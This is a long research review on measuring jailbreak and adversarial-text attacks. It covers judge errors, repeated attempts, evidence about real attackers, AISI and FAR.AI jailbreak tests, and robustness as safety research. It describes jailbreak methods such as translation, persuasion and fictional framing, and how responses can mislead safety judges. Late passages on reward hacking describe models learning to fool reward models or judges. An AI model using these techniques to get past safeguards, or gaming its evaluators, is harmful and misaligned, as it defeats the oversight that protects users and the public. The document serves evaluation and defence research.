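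Repeating an unchanged request can also rival elaborate attacks. Chu, Liu and colleagues tried each jailbreak about 50 times per request but tried the unchanged requests only once, and those succeeded 31% of the time against the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unchanged requests 50 times at a high temperature and got a success rate of 83%. In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% and many of the others scored less than 60%. The two groups used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But the original comparison could not separate the effect of each jailbreak's wording from the effect of the extra attempts.

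### Three judges and eight attacks

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested how much the judge and the number of attempts matter. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using 50 requests from AdvBench (2023) and three judging procedures.

Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The second procedure uses a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses. In the third, the language model Qwen3-30B follows StrongREJECT's written instructions. It decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0) and rates its specificity s and convincingness c from 1 to 5. The score is

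z = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8,

and anything above 0.5 counts as a success. For example, a response rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and succeeds, while one rated 3 and 3 scores exactly 0.5 and fails.

The table gives the average ASR over the three targets.

| Kind of attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
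| Repeated revision by a second model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target itself | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Gradient search | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Genetic search | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Example dialogues | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation ranks first under two of the judges and last under the third. To see why, Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's responses and found that in 31 of 50 cases the model had translated the request back into English instead of answering it. These responses contain no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts them as successes even though they give the attacker nothing useful.

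Which judge was stricter depended on the type of attack. The classifier gave translation a far higher success rate than Qwen3-30B did, but it found no successes for fictional scenarios, where Qwen3-30B's rate was 37.3%. Persuasion may have ranked first under Qwen3-30B partly because the same model had generated the persuasive prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues then changed the number of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Originally, the fictional scenario got one response per request and succeeded on 32%, while rewriting got up to 25 responses and succeeded on 64%. When each got at most five responses, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the reversal can't be attributed to the number of responses alone. The two attacks also still used different amounts of computation,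 because rewriting makes extra calls to the model.

In the last experiment, the researchers sent each of the 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 100 times. The attack success rate had been 0% by all three judges with a single attempt. With 100 attempts, it was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. One of the researchers estimated the true rate at about 42% from an informal reading, which suggests that many of the successes were real and that a single refusal is weak evidence of safety.

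All three models are small, and two date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026. Nguyen and colleagues did not check any of the judges against independent human labels, repeat the full experiment, test for statistical significance, or fully document which responses each judge saw. The translation result is still convincing because the gap is very large and the content of the responses explains much of it. The exact ranking of the other attacks is much less certain.

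### How judge errors distort the rate

A judge can miss real successes or report false ones. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one response per request, the expected ASR is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make equally safe models look different. Suppose attacks truly succeed on 50% of requests against both models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. If the judge's TPR is 90% and its FPR is 30% for the first model, that model's measured ASR will be about 60%. If the rates are 76% and 16% for the second, its measured ASR will be about 46%. Reporting only the judge's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both models.

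The error rates measured for the MLCommons judge cannot be used to correct the benchmark's results. Maple and colleagues checked the judge against 859 responses labelled by people and found that it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of responses in the main test, even from perfectly safe models, but the reported share of unsafe responses was 18.65%. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than those in the main test.

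The human labels also have limits. Nine people labelled 40 of the responses, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement. A single person labelled the rest.

Small faults in a judge can change a ranking. Niloy and Rahaman used a keyword judge whose list of refusal phrases contained straight apostrophes but not curly ones. The resulting ASR was 16.8% for Llama 3 8B and 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, which made the newer model look much less robust. With a language model as the judge, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. At least 49 of the 102 supposed successes against Llama 3.1 were refusals with curly apostrophes, and correcting those alone would lower its rate to about 21%.

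With the second judge, Niloy and Rahaman counted a response as a success if it was harmful or partly harmful, which gave an ASR of 29.1% over all attacks and models. Counting only the fully harmful responses would have given 2.6%. They had not yet validated either judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a labeller without expert training found much lower rates of harm, so they treat the main figure as provisional.

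Style can mislead judges as well. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes such as a different writing style raised the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered the responses specifically to mislead the judges, some judges classified every harmful response as safe.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic results. It ran five common kinds of attack on four open models, collected human ratings of 6,642 responses, and compared four published judges with those ratings. It concluded that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

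That conclusion applies to difficult cases. People rated only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. For the comparison between attacks and models, the researchers also balanced the sample so that half the responses were harmful. A judge could score near 50% on this sample and still be right about most responses in an ordinary test.

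The sample shows how many false successes can reach a results table. The paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, so people rejected 78% of the responses the first judge had flagged. It attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but it also states that the lowest harm rating was the most common, which supports the counts. However, the raters looked for willingness to comply and counted instructions as harmful even if they would not work. A judge that looks for useful detail would rate some responses differently from the raters even if it made no mistakes.

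Xu and colleagues got much better results from 300 JailbreakBench examples labelled by three experts. A judge made up of several cooperating language models produced an ASR within 0.34 percentage points of the experts'. Llama Guard was off by 8.33 points but ran 47 times as fast. A judge's errors can cancel out in the overall rate, as when it misses ten successes and counts ten failures as successes. But the multi-model judge scored 0.99 out of 1 on F1, which penalises both kinds of error, so nearly all its individual verdicts must have been correct. The examples included some that no judge had selected in advance, which may be why the results differ so much from those of *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

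### False successes over many attempts

Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one false success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if f is 1% and K is 50, an attack that never works would have a measured ASR of about 39.5%.

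In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one attack sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request. With that many responses, even a judge that wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 harmless responses as harmful would almost certainly report a success, even if the attack had failed. Another attack used a judge's scores to guide its search, which can lead it towards responses that the judge wrongly scores as harmful.

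The audit recommends multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people confirm. An ASR of 60% with a precision of 50% would become 30%. This corrects for false successes on average, but not for successes the judge missed. The audit also recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request, so the result does not depend on a single doubtful one.

### Defences that share the judge's blind spots

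A defence can also appear to work because the judge makes the same mistakes as the defence. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful responses, and a filter blocks the 80 it detects. If the judge uses the same classifier as the filter, it will label the other 20 safe, and the measured ASR will be 0% even though 20 harmful responses reached the user. A judge that makes different mistakes would have detected some of them.

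In Security Cube, Xu and colleagues tested Llama Guard as a defence and also used it as their second judge. It screened prompts as a defence but assessed responses as a judge, so its errors in the two roles need not match. When Llama Guard and GPT-4o, the other judge, disagreed, people decided. This protects the results from mistakes that only one judge made, but not from mistakes both made.

A defence can benefit from the judge's errors even if it contains no classifier. Eiras and colleagues' results suggest that if a defence changes the style of a model's responses, the judge may recognise fewer of the harmful ones. The change could also make harmless responses look harmful. Comparing the judge with human labels separately for each defence would reveal both problems. Even with an accurate judge, the results would cover only the attacks tested, and an attack adapted to the defence might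 still succeed.

### Changing models and hidden settings

Companies often update or withdraw commercial models without notice. If a researcher repeats a test six months later and gets a lower ASR, the cause may be a new version of the model, a new filter in front of it or chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models for this reason and because companies often suspended accounts that sent harmful requests. MLCommons likewise tested only models with public weights. This makes results easier to repeat but leaves out most of the systems people use.

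Security Cube includes five closed models, but its results table gives a dated version for only two of them. Public weights do not fully solve the problem if researchers run the models through an outside service. MLCommons selected ten models but lost two when the hosting company changed what it offered.

Small technical choices also affect the ASR when the model stays the same. Beyer and colleagues ran one gradient-search attack on Llama 3.1 8B while varying the conversation format, the filter for unusable symbols and the model's numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% across these reasonable set-ups, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation.

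Many test sets are also too small to distinguish attacks with similar success rates. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. For 25 successes in 50, the interval is about 36% to 64%. Most of the commonly used sets contain 100 to 500 requests, and some papers use as few as 40. These intervals account only for the choice of requests, not for errors by the judge or differences between runs.

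### Reporting rules

The audits largely agree that a paper should define success, give the judge's threshold, and state whether the ASR counts single responses or requests with at least one success. It should also report the maximum number of responses per request, the stopping rule, and the number of calls to any helper models. Nguyen and colleagues recommend showing the ASR at several attempt limits, because attacks may rank differently after 50 attempts than after one.

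Researchers should give unchanged requests as many attempts as the attack gets. They should use a judge that is independent of the attack and, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, measure its errors separately for each attack and each target. Beyer and colleagues also recommend reporting confidence intervals and results on the full test set. Researchers need to record the exact version of each model, the date of the test and all settings that affect the responses.

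The main disagreement is over whether to publish the prompts. Nguyen and colleagues want papers to release the exact requests so others can repeat the test. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts because publication could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass the test. One compromise is to keep the records and give independent auditors access, though other researchers must then rely on the auditors.

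Under these rules, a paper would replace "the attack has an ASR of 60%" with something like this (all figures are invented): "With up to ten responses per request, the attack obtained at least one specific and usable answer to 30 of 50 requests (60%, 95% confidence interval 45% to 74%). Sending each request unchanged ten times obtained such an answer to 12 of them (24%). Two people who did not know which method had produced each response checked every success the judge reported and a random sample of the failures, and the counts include their corrections."

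## Evidence from deployed systems and real attackers

Even a carefully measured attack success rate describes only what researchers can do to a model. Spammers, fraudsters and abusive commenters have different aims and often much less expertise. Evidence about them comes mainly from case studies, surveys of people who build AI systems, and tests of deployed products.

### The small-change rule

Under the usual rule in work on defences for image models, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found this rule in well over fifty papers and asked which real attackers would have to follow it. They looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack and where the change would have to be unnoticeable, but found no convincing example.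 A hidden change may help attackers avoid blame or use the same trick for longer, but attackers who can't hide a change can still make an obvious one or start from a different input.

Their alternative was to sort attackers by what they may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
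| Any input that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
| Any input that carries certain content | Spam, working malware or an objectionable post |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Pirates who stream boxing matches make large, obvious changes to the video because their viewers will accept a badly cropped picture. Most people who attack text filters belong in the fourth row of the table. A spammer can write a new advertisement from scratch, so there is no original text to stay close to. Spammers also put their message in an image, where a filter that reads only text will not find it.

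Attackers may also have easier options. Research papers often use the example of someone who adds subtle marks to a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

Most defence papers assume that the defender moves first, releasing one model that must then withstand every later attack. Operators of a spam filter can instead collect the messages that got through and retrain the filter on them, so a filter that is easy to beat once may still be useful.

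Gilmer and colleagues call their examples sketches, and most concern images or sound. They show that the small-change rule lacks a clear justification in security, but they don't measure how often these attacks happen.

### Tasks in text attack papers

In 2022, Chen and colleagues made a similar complaint about research on text and tested it with a survey and an experiment. All 11 attack papers in their survey tested attacks on sentiment analysis and nine tested them on textual entailment, but only three included a task with an obvious attacker (fake news in two papers and hate speech in the third). The list is short, but it includes TextFooler, BERT-Attack and the genetic attack, which many later studies reuse.

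Chen and colleagues also think attack papers should prioritise getting a harmful message past the filter intact and with little effort over keeping changes small and the writing fluent. They accept that fluent spam or fake news is more effective, so small changes and fluency still matter when they don't conflict with the main goals. They add that anyone can be an attacker, but many published methods need a synonym database or a second language model.

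They released Advbench (2022) to encourage tests on more relevant tasks. It is unrelated to AdvBench (2023) and contains ten existing datasets, two for each of five tasks: detecting misinformation, disinformation, toxic comments, spam, and sensitive information in company emails. Both disinformation datasets consist of product reviews.

Some of these datasets only roughly represent the security problem. The misinformation datasets label articles by publisher, so an article from the satirical website The Onion counts as untrustworthy, even though satirists are not trying to get past a misinformation filter. One of the review datasets relies on whether Amazon marked a review as verified, which doesn't establish whether the review is honest.

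### A simple attack compared with established ones

Chen and colleagues' own attack, ROCKET, follows fixed rules that anyone could apply. It makes small spelling changes and adds unrelated words that are common in harmless texts. The researchers drew the rules from social media posts, practitioners' experience, competition reports, earlier papers and their own intuition.

They compared ROCKET with five established attacks on BERT models trained for each task. Every attack had access only to the model's decisions. The table shows ROCKET and the two attacks that beat it on at least one dataset, with each attack's success rate (ASR) and average number of queries. They ran DeepWordBug, which misspells words, at two strengths, and the table gives results for the stronger one.

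| Dataset | BERT-Attack: ASR | Queries | DeepWordBug: ASR | Queries | ROCKET: ASR | Queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misinformation (LUN) | 7.0% | 3,967 | 0.2% | 287 | 7.2% | 300 |
| Misinformation (SATNews) | 30.6% | 5,102 | 1.9% | 431 | 4.4% | 324 |
| Reviews (Amazon-LB) | 43.0% | 1,625 | 12.4% | 162 | 38.7% | 219 |
| Reviews (CGFake) | 94.6% | 401 | 68.8% | 75 | 97.2% | 37 |
| Toxic tweets (HSOL) | 56.8% | 139 | 85.4% | 22 | 72.4% | 19 |
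| Toxic comments (Jigsaw2018) | 40.4% | 451 | 57.6% | 46 | 64.2% | 79 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 2.2% | 4,336 | 0.0% | 264 | 1.1% | 60 |
| Spam (Enron) | 1.4% | 2,955 | 0.0% | 182 | 6.5% | 57 |
| Sensitive emails (EDENCE) | 90.3% | 141 | 79.9% | 27 | 84.5% | 21 |
| Sensitive emails (FAS) | 92.4% | 306 | 77.6% | 40 | 82.0% | 53 |

ROCKET had the highest success rate on four of the ten datasets, BERT-Attack on five and DeepWordBug on one. ROCKET's clearest advantage was its low number of queries. BERT-Attack needed about 6 to 72 times as many. DeepWordBug used fewer queries than ROCKET on four datasets but succeeded less often on all four.

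On the two spam datasets, no established attack succeeded on more than 2.2% of the emails, and ROCKET succeeded on at most 6.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute the low rates to the lack of confidence scores and to distinctive features in the data. BERT classified over 99% of the unaltered emails correctly. The result shows that not all text classifiers are easy to fool, but it is weaker evidence about modern spam filtering, because one of the datasets dates from 2006 and a real spammer could write a new email instead of altering an old one.

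Some of BERT-Attack's successes would have been useless to an attacker because the altered text lost its harmful meaning. Three people rated how well the altered reviews and toxic posts kept that meaning, from 0 to 2. BERT-Attack averaged 0.45 for reviews and 0.35 for toxic posts, while ROCKET averaged 1.78 and 1.98. DeepWordBug scored 2.00 for reviews but only 1.03 for toxic posts, so its lead on the tweets is doubtful too. Nobody rated the sensitive emails, so BERT-Attack may have kept its advantage there.

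The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the older attacks. TextFooler and BERT-Attack were designed to use confidence scores, and without them TextFooler never succeeded on more than 24% of texts. Chen and colleagues tested no attack built for a decision-only setting, although their survey lists one.

ROCKET is not entirely realistic either. It added 180 harmless words to tweets that averaged 14 words, making them far longer than the 280 characters Twitter then allowed. Choosing the added words required labelled examples, and Chen and colleagues adjusted the settings for each task partly according to how well the attack worked. An attacker would need extra queries to make those adjustments. Even without these, ROCKET used a reported 300 queries per news article, and Chen and colleagues criticise other attacks for similar query counts.

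They also tested a defence that looks for unusual word substitutions and reverses them. On the toxic tweets, it restored 85% of TextFooler's successful examples but only 13% of ROCKET's. A defence against synonym swaps may therefore offer little protection against misspellings. They did not try a spellchecker or a rule against long strings of repeated words, so the result does not show that ROCKET is hard to stop.

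### Phishing, spam and a contest

Chen and colleagues had little direct evidence about real attackers. They showed five altered posts from Chinese social media and cited a study of images in illicit advertising. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked at systems in commercial use. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

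The researchers then got data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers studied a small number of the others by hand. The attackers had used tricks that security experts had known for decades. The project's website provides screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

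This is good evidence that simple tricks work against a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones, because the sample contained only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. A very successful attack would have made the detector confidently classify a phishing page as legitimate, which would have kept the page out of the sample. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues conclude, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

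Their second case was Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and each layer combines machine learning with other techniques. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which message or layer caused a block. An experiment on a single classifier that answers every query immediately leaves out most of these obstacles.

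The third case was a public contest in 2021, in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their own expertise. Ranking these teams by queries therefore gives a different order from ranking them by submission time, which is only a rough guide to how long they worked. Contestants also have different incentives from criminals, who aren't scored on queries and may care more about finishing quickly.

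Research papers seldom report this kind of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none included the cost of people's time.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats, for systems that detect network intrusions, the claim that real attackers do not use gradients. But it cites earlier work by Apruzzese, so it is not new evidence for the claim.

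### Surveys of practitioners

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. Twenty-four of them (17%) said someone had got round one of their AI systems. When asked for details, only five described attacks on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning. The rest described data breaches or ordinary security problems, or gave too little detail to classify.

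Even the three evasion cases are uncertain. One respondent wrote about users who "spam to optimize their strategy for job search". The other two described image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

The report most relevant to text filters came from a respondent who had seen users post different comments to find out what triggered the abuse and spam filters, then share what they learned with others. The respondent mentioned this in answer to a question about a different kind of attack, so it is not among the three evasion cases. It supports Chen and colleagues' description of attackers who work by trial and error, but it also shows that they can cooperate. A limit on queries per account is less effective if many people pool their results.

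A later study, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 271 practitioners about what outsiders could do with a company's AI system. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both see the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. For black-box attacks, which require only the ability to submit inputs, the share was 34.6%. The next table compares the number of queries that practitioners said were possible with the number needed by 11 black-box attacks from research papers.

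| Number of queries | Practitioners whose system allowed this many | Research attacks that needed this many |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a range of query numbers that is uncommon in practice. The mismatch is smaller than the table suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit. The last rows add up to at least 24% of systems that would allow enough queries for such an attack, compared with about 44% for an attack that needs only a handful. Reducing the number of queries therefore makes an attack usable on more systems, but many systems would also allow the typical research attack.

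Both surveys relied on unpaid volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America. They covered all kinds of machine learning, and the second left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. They provide little evidence of how often people attack chat models.

### Missing and misleading incident reports

Companies can report only the attacks they notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, most of which lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their machine-learning systems. This matters especially for evasion. A successful attack on a spam filter looks like an ordinary email, so the company may never know that the filter failed unless someone complains.

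Recording attacks is also difficult. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, found that there were still no practical standards for reporting AI security incidents, and proposed a classification scheme with the help of practitioners. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that the problem remains, listing manipulated inputs among the incidents for which organisations have no clear way to detect an attack, identify the attacker or repair the damage. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare.

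Lists of incidents can also exaggerate the threat. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. Academics carried out some of these attacks on real products, without malicious intent. These cases show that an attack is possible, but not that a criminal would find it worthwhile.

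### Effort needed to defeat chat models

For chat models, evaluators have begun to measure the attacker's effort directly. In the best-known example, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported a 40-fold rise in the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak. This measure includes the human work that Apruzzese and colleagues found missing from research papers. It is also easier to interpret than an attack success rate, because a government can compare the hours needed with how long a particular kind of attacker might be willing to work.

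The 40-fold figure comes from a comparison of only two models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes it as an improvement "between model generations", which makes it sound more general than it is. AISI has studied more than 30 leading systems, but it reports that safeguards vary between models and that the large increases apply only to certain kinds of request.

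The number of expert hours needed to break a model also depends on the experts and their tools. A tester who already knows several methods will be faster than a newcomer, and someone who copies a published jailbreak may need only minutes. Automation can reduce the human work further. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attack with such a tool may mainly require computing power, so counting only human hours would make the model look safer than it is.

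Researchers can instead estimate the cost of a jailbreak in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports July 2026 tests of how much it cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts.

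All four models were tested under the same conditions, so the comparison is more useful than separate reports from their developers. Some companies' safeguards were much stronger than others', even among models released at about the same time. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that at least one developer already used, which suggests that the companies with weaker safeguards could have done better with existing methods. However, "held" means only that the testers did not succeed, and someone with more money, more time or a new method might.

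These tests do not measure how often people misuse chat models. A professional tester's job is to break the model, whereas a criminal may give up, use another model or find the information elsewhere. Testers also concentrate on the most dangerous requests, which companies guard against most carefully. AISI found that other harmful content was much easier to obtain, so the time testers needed to get help with biological misuse would be a poor guide to the time needed for harassment, for example.

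Much of the evidence also depends on what companies and evaluators agree to share. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In its report, it combines results without comparing named developers and withholds details of the most dangerous tests. This secrecy is justified, but it prevents outsiders from checking how long each test took or whether the models included are typical. Developers know the most about real attacks because they hold the records of what users type, and they can choose which cases to publish.

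### How researchers disclose weaknesses

In computer security, researchers who find a weakness usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means they tell the company privately, give it time to fix the problem and then publish. Lent and colleagues looked for this practice in their sample of 80 security papers, published between 2019 and 2024, and found none that stated its authors had followed it.

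Lent and colleagues relied on the text of the papers, so they may have missed researchers who contacted a company without mentioning it. Many researchers in the sample also attacked old public models such as BERT and RoBERTa, where disclosure would achieve less because anyone can keep using a downloaded copy. But the papers on newer commercial models did not mention disclosure either. Lent and colleagues cite a 2024 paper from outside the sample by Carlini and others, who reported a weakness to OpenAI and published only after the company had responded.

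Weaknesses in language models are also harder to fix than most software faults, which a programmer can often repair by changing a few lines. A faulty model may need expensive retraining or may have no complete fix. A researcher who tests one attack on twenty models may have to report it to twenty organisations, some of which no longer maintain their model. Lent and colleagues still recommend trying to contact them 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper.

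Lent and colleagues also recommend releasing the attack code when appropriate. Of the 80 papers, 36% had no usable code, either because the researchers had released none or because the link was dead or led to an empty page. They argue that withholding code often hurts defenders more than criminals, because criminals will make time to rebuild a useful attack and busy defenders may not. This is plausible for simple attacks on text classifiers, but less convincing for a working universal jailbreak, which someone with no technical skill could copy and use the same day.

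Half of the papers (51%) did not discuss ethics, and the rest disagreed about the risks. Some researchers wrote that nobody could misuse a defence, while others warned that attackers could study it to find a way round. The papers also focused heavily on English, which appeared in 97% of them. Lent and colleagues warn that attackers can use less common languages to get past a model's safeguards. They advise researchers to test more of these languages and to consult their speakers, whom a published weakness could otherwise harm.

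## The place of robustness work in machine-learning safety

Researchers studied adversarial text for years before many of them described this work as safety research. Dalvi and colleagues wrote about spam filters, and Jia and Liang about reading comprehension. Robustness became a recognised problem in AI safety through research agendas, which are papers that list a field's open problems and suggest how to work on them.

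### Robustness in the safety agendas

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, meaning harmful results that a system's designers did not intend. It supports work on security but does not cover it. Its main example is an office-cleaning robot that could go wrong in five ways. The robot might knock over a vase to save time, or cover up a mess because its reward depends on seeing none. It might throw away something valuable because asking people about every object takes too long, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting. It might clean an office with harsh chemicals that had worked well on factory floors.

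The paper calls the problem with the chemicals a lack of robustness to distributional shift. A robust system would usually perform well in unfamiliar conditions and recognise when it was performing badly. This differs from adversarial robustness because nobody chooses the conditions to make the system fail.

Amodei and colleagues discussed adversarial examples in connection with reward hacking, which they illustrated with a cleaning robot that hides messes. If a neural network judges whether an office is clean, the robot may find a way to get a high score for a dirty one. They suggested training the network on adversarial examples, but warned that this would prevent only some kinds of reward hacking.

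Later papers reorganised these problems. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a 2018 scheme by Ortega and Maini with three parts: specification (giving a system the right goal), robustness (keeping it safe when something disturbs it) and assurance (understanding and controlling it). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five original problems with real cases to look for aspects missing from the definitions.

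Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) gave attackers much more attention in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Their agenda has four areas: robustness, monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour), alignment (giving models the right goals) and external safety (reducing risks around the model, such as cyberattacks). A 2022 version, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises, calls the last area systemic safety. Half of the robustness area is about rare events, such as the 2010 stock-market crash, and the other half is about adversarial attacks.

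Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to look beyond tiny changes to images. A malicious program, for example, can evade a detector without resembling a harmless program. They also suggested studying defences for systems that attackers can query only a few times. Their example targets were detectors for intruders, malware and copyright violations. They did not mention text classifiers in this part of the agenda, so it covered attacks on NLP systems only as a case of the general robustness problem.

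The agenda also left out some of the reasons behind it. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential). The post presented many of the same topics as ways to reduce that risk.

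The remark shows that at least one of the paper's four authors had a further motive. It is not evidence that the other three shared it, or that researchers who took up the topics did. The paper's argument does not depend on existential risk, so readers can judge it separately from that motive.

The post gave adversarial robustness its highest rating for importance and its lowest for neglect, since many people already worked on it. It explained that much of this work used images because gradient-based attacks are much stronger on images than on text, so images better show what a powerful attacker could do. One criticism it listed was that little knowledge seemed to have passed between image and text research. The existential-risk argument therefore gave NLP robustness only indirect support at the time.

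### Misuse of deployed models

The simplest argument for counting robustness as safety is that people already misuse deployed models, so a model that resists misuse does less harm. The possible harm also grows as models learn more, because an attacker gains more by getting past the refusals of a model that knows more. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 chat models and found that the more capable ones generally scored higher on tests of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, with correlations between 81% and 88%.

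The best objection to the argument from misuse is that real attackers seldom use the methods that researchers study. Apruzzese and colleagues found phishing pages that relied on tricks known for decades, and a classifier that withstands TextFooler may still miss a misspelled insult. But this objection is about which attacks researchers choose to study, and misuse remains a problem whichever methods people use. Someone who misspells an insult to get it published and someone who writes a jailbreak by hand are both designing inputs to defeat a safeguard. The argument therefore supports research on jailbreaks and simple evasion much more strongly than research on synonym swaps in film reviews.

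Ren and colleagues also quote a more radical objection, that misuse is a distraction. On this view, nobody knows how to control an artificial general intelligence (AGI), so building one would kill everyone whether its builders meant well or not. The objection depends on a disputed prediction about future systems. Even someone who accepts the prediction can want to prevent fraud, harassment and cyberattacks in the meantime, none of which require AGI.

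### Models that train or oversee other models

Developers also use models to train and check other models. For example, a reward model learns from human judgements to score answers, and developers then train a chat model to give answers that score higher. The reward model's mistakes matter more than its average accuracy suggests, because training pushes the chat model towards high-scoring answers even when the scores are wrong.

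Suppose a reward model scores 10,000 possible answers accurately except for ten useless ones, which it scores above all the others. Picking an answer at random gives a 0.1% chance of getting one of those ten, while picking the highest-scoring answer always gives one. Real training searches less thoroughly, but it also tends to favour answers that the reward model overrates, even without a human attacker.

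Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to models that represent human values or watch other systems for destructive behaviour. Eiras and colleagues found a similar problem in the automatic judges used in jailbreak tests, which they misled by altering harmful responses. A model trained to satisfy such a judge could come to produce responses that mislead it in the same way, even if nobody intended this.

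A strong objection is that people can correct the reward model during training. They check the chat model's latest answers for undeserved scores and retrain the reward model on the corrections. The reward model then has to be accurate only for the answers the chat model currently gives, which is much easier than being accurate for every possible answer.

Human correction works as long as people notice a model's mistakes and correct them faster than training produces new ones. It fails if an answer misleads the people checking it, for example through a subtle error in a long computer program. Robustness is therefore most valuable for tasks that people find hard to check, which are also the tasks developers most want a model's help with.

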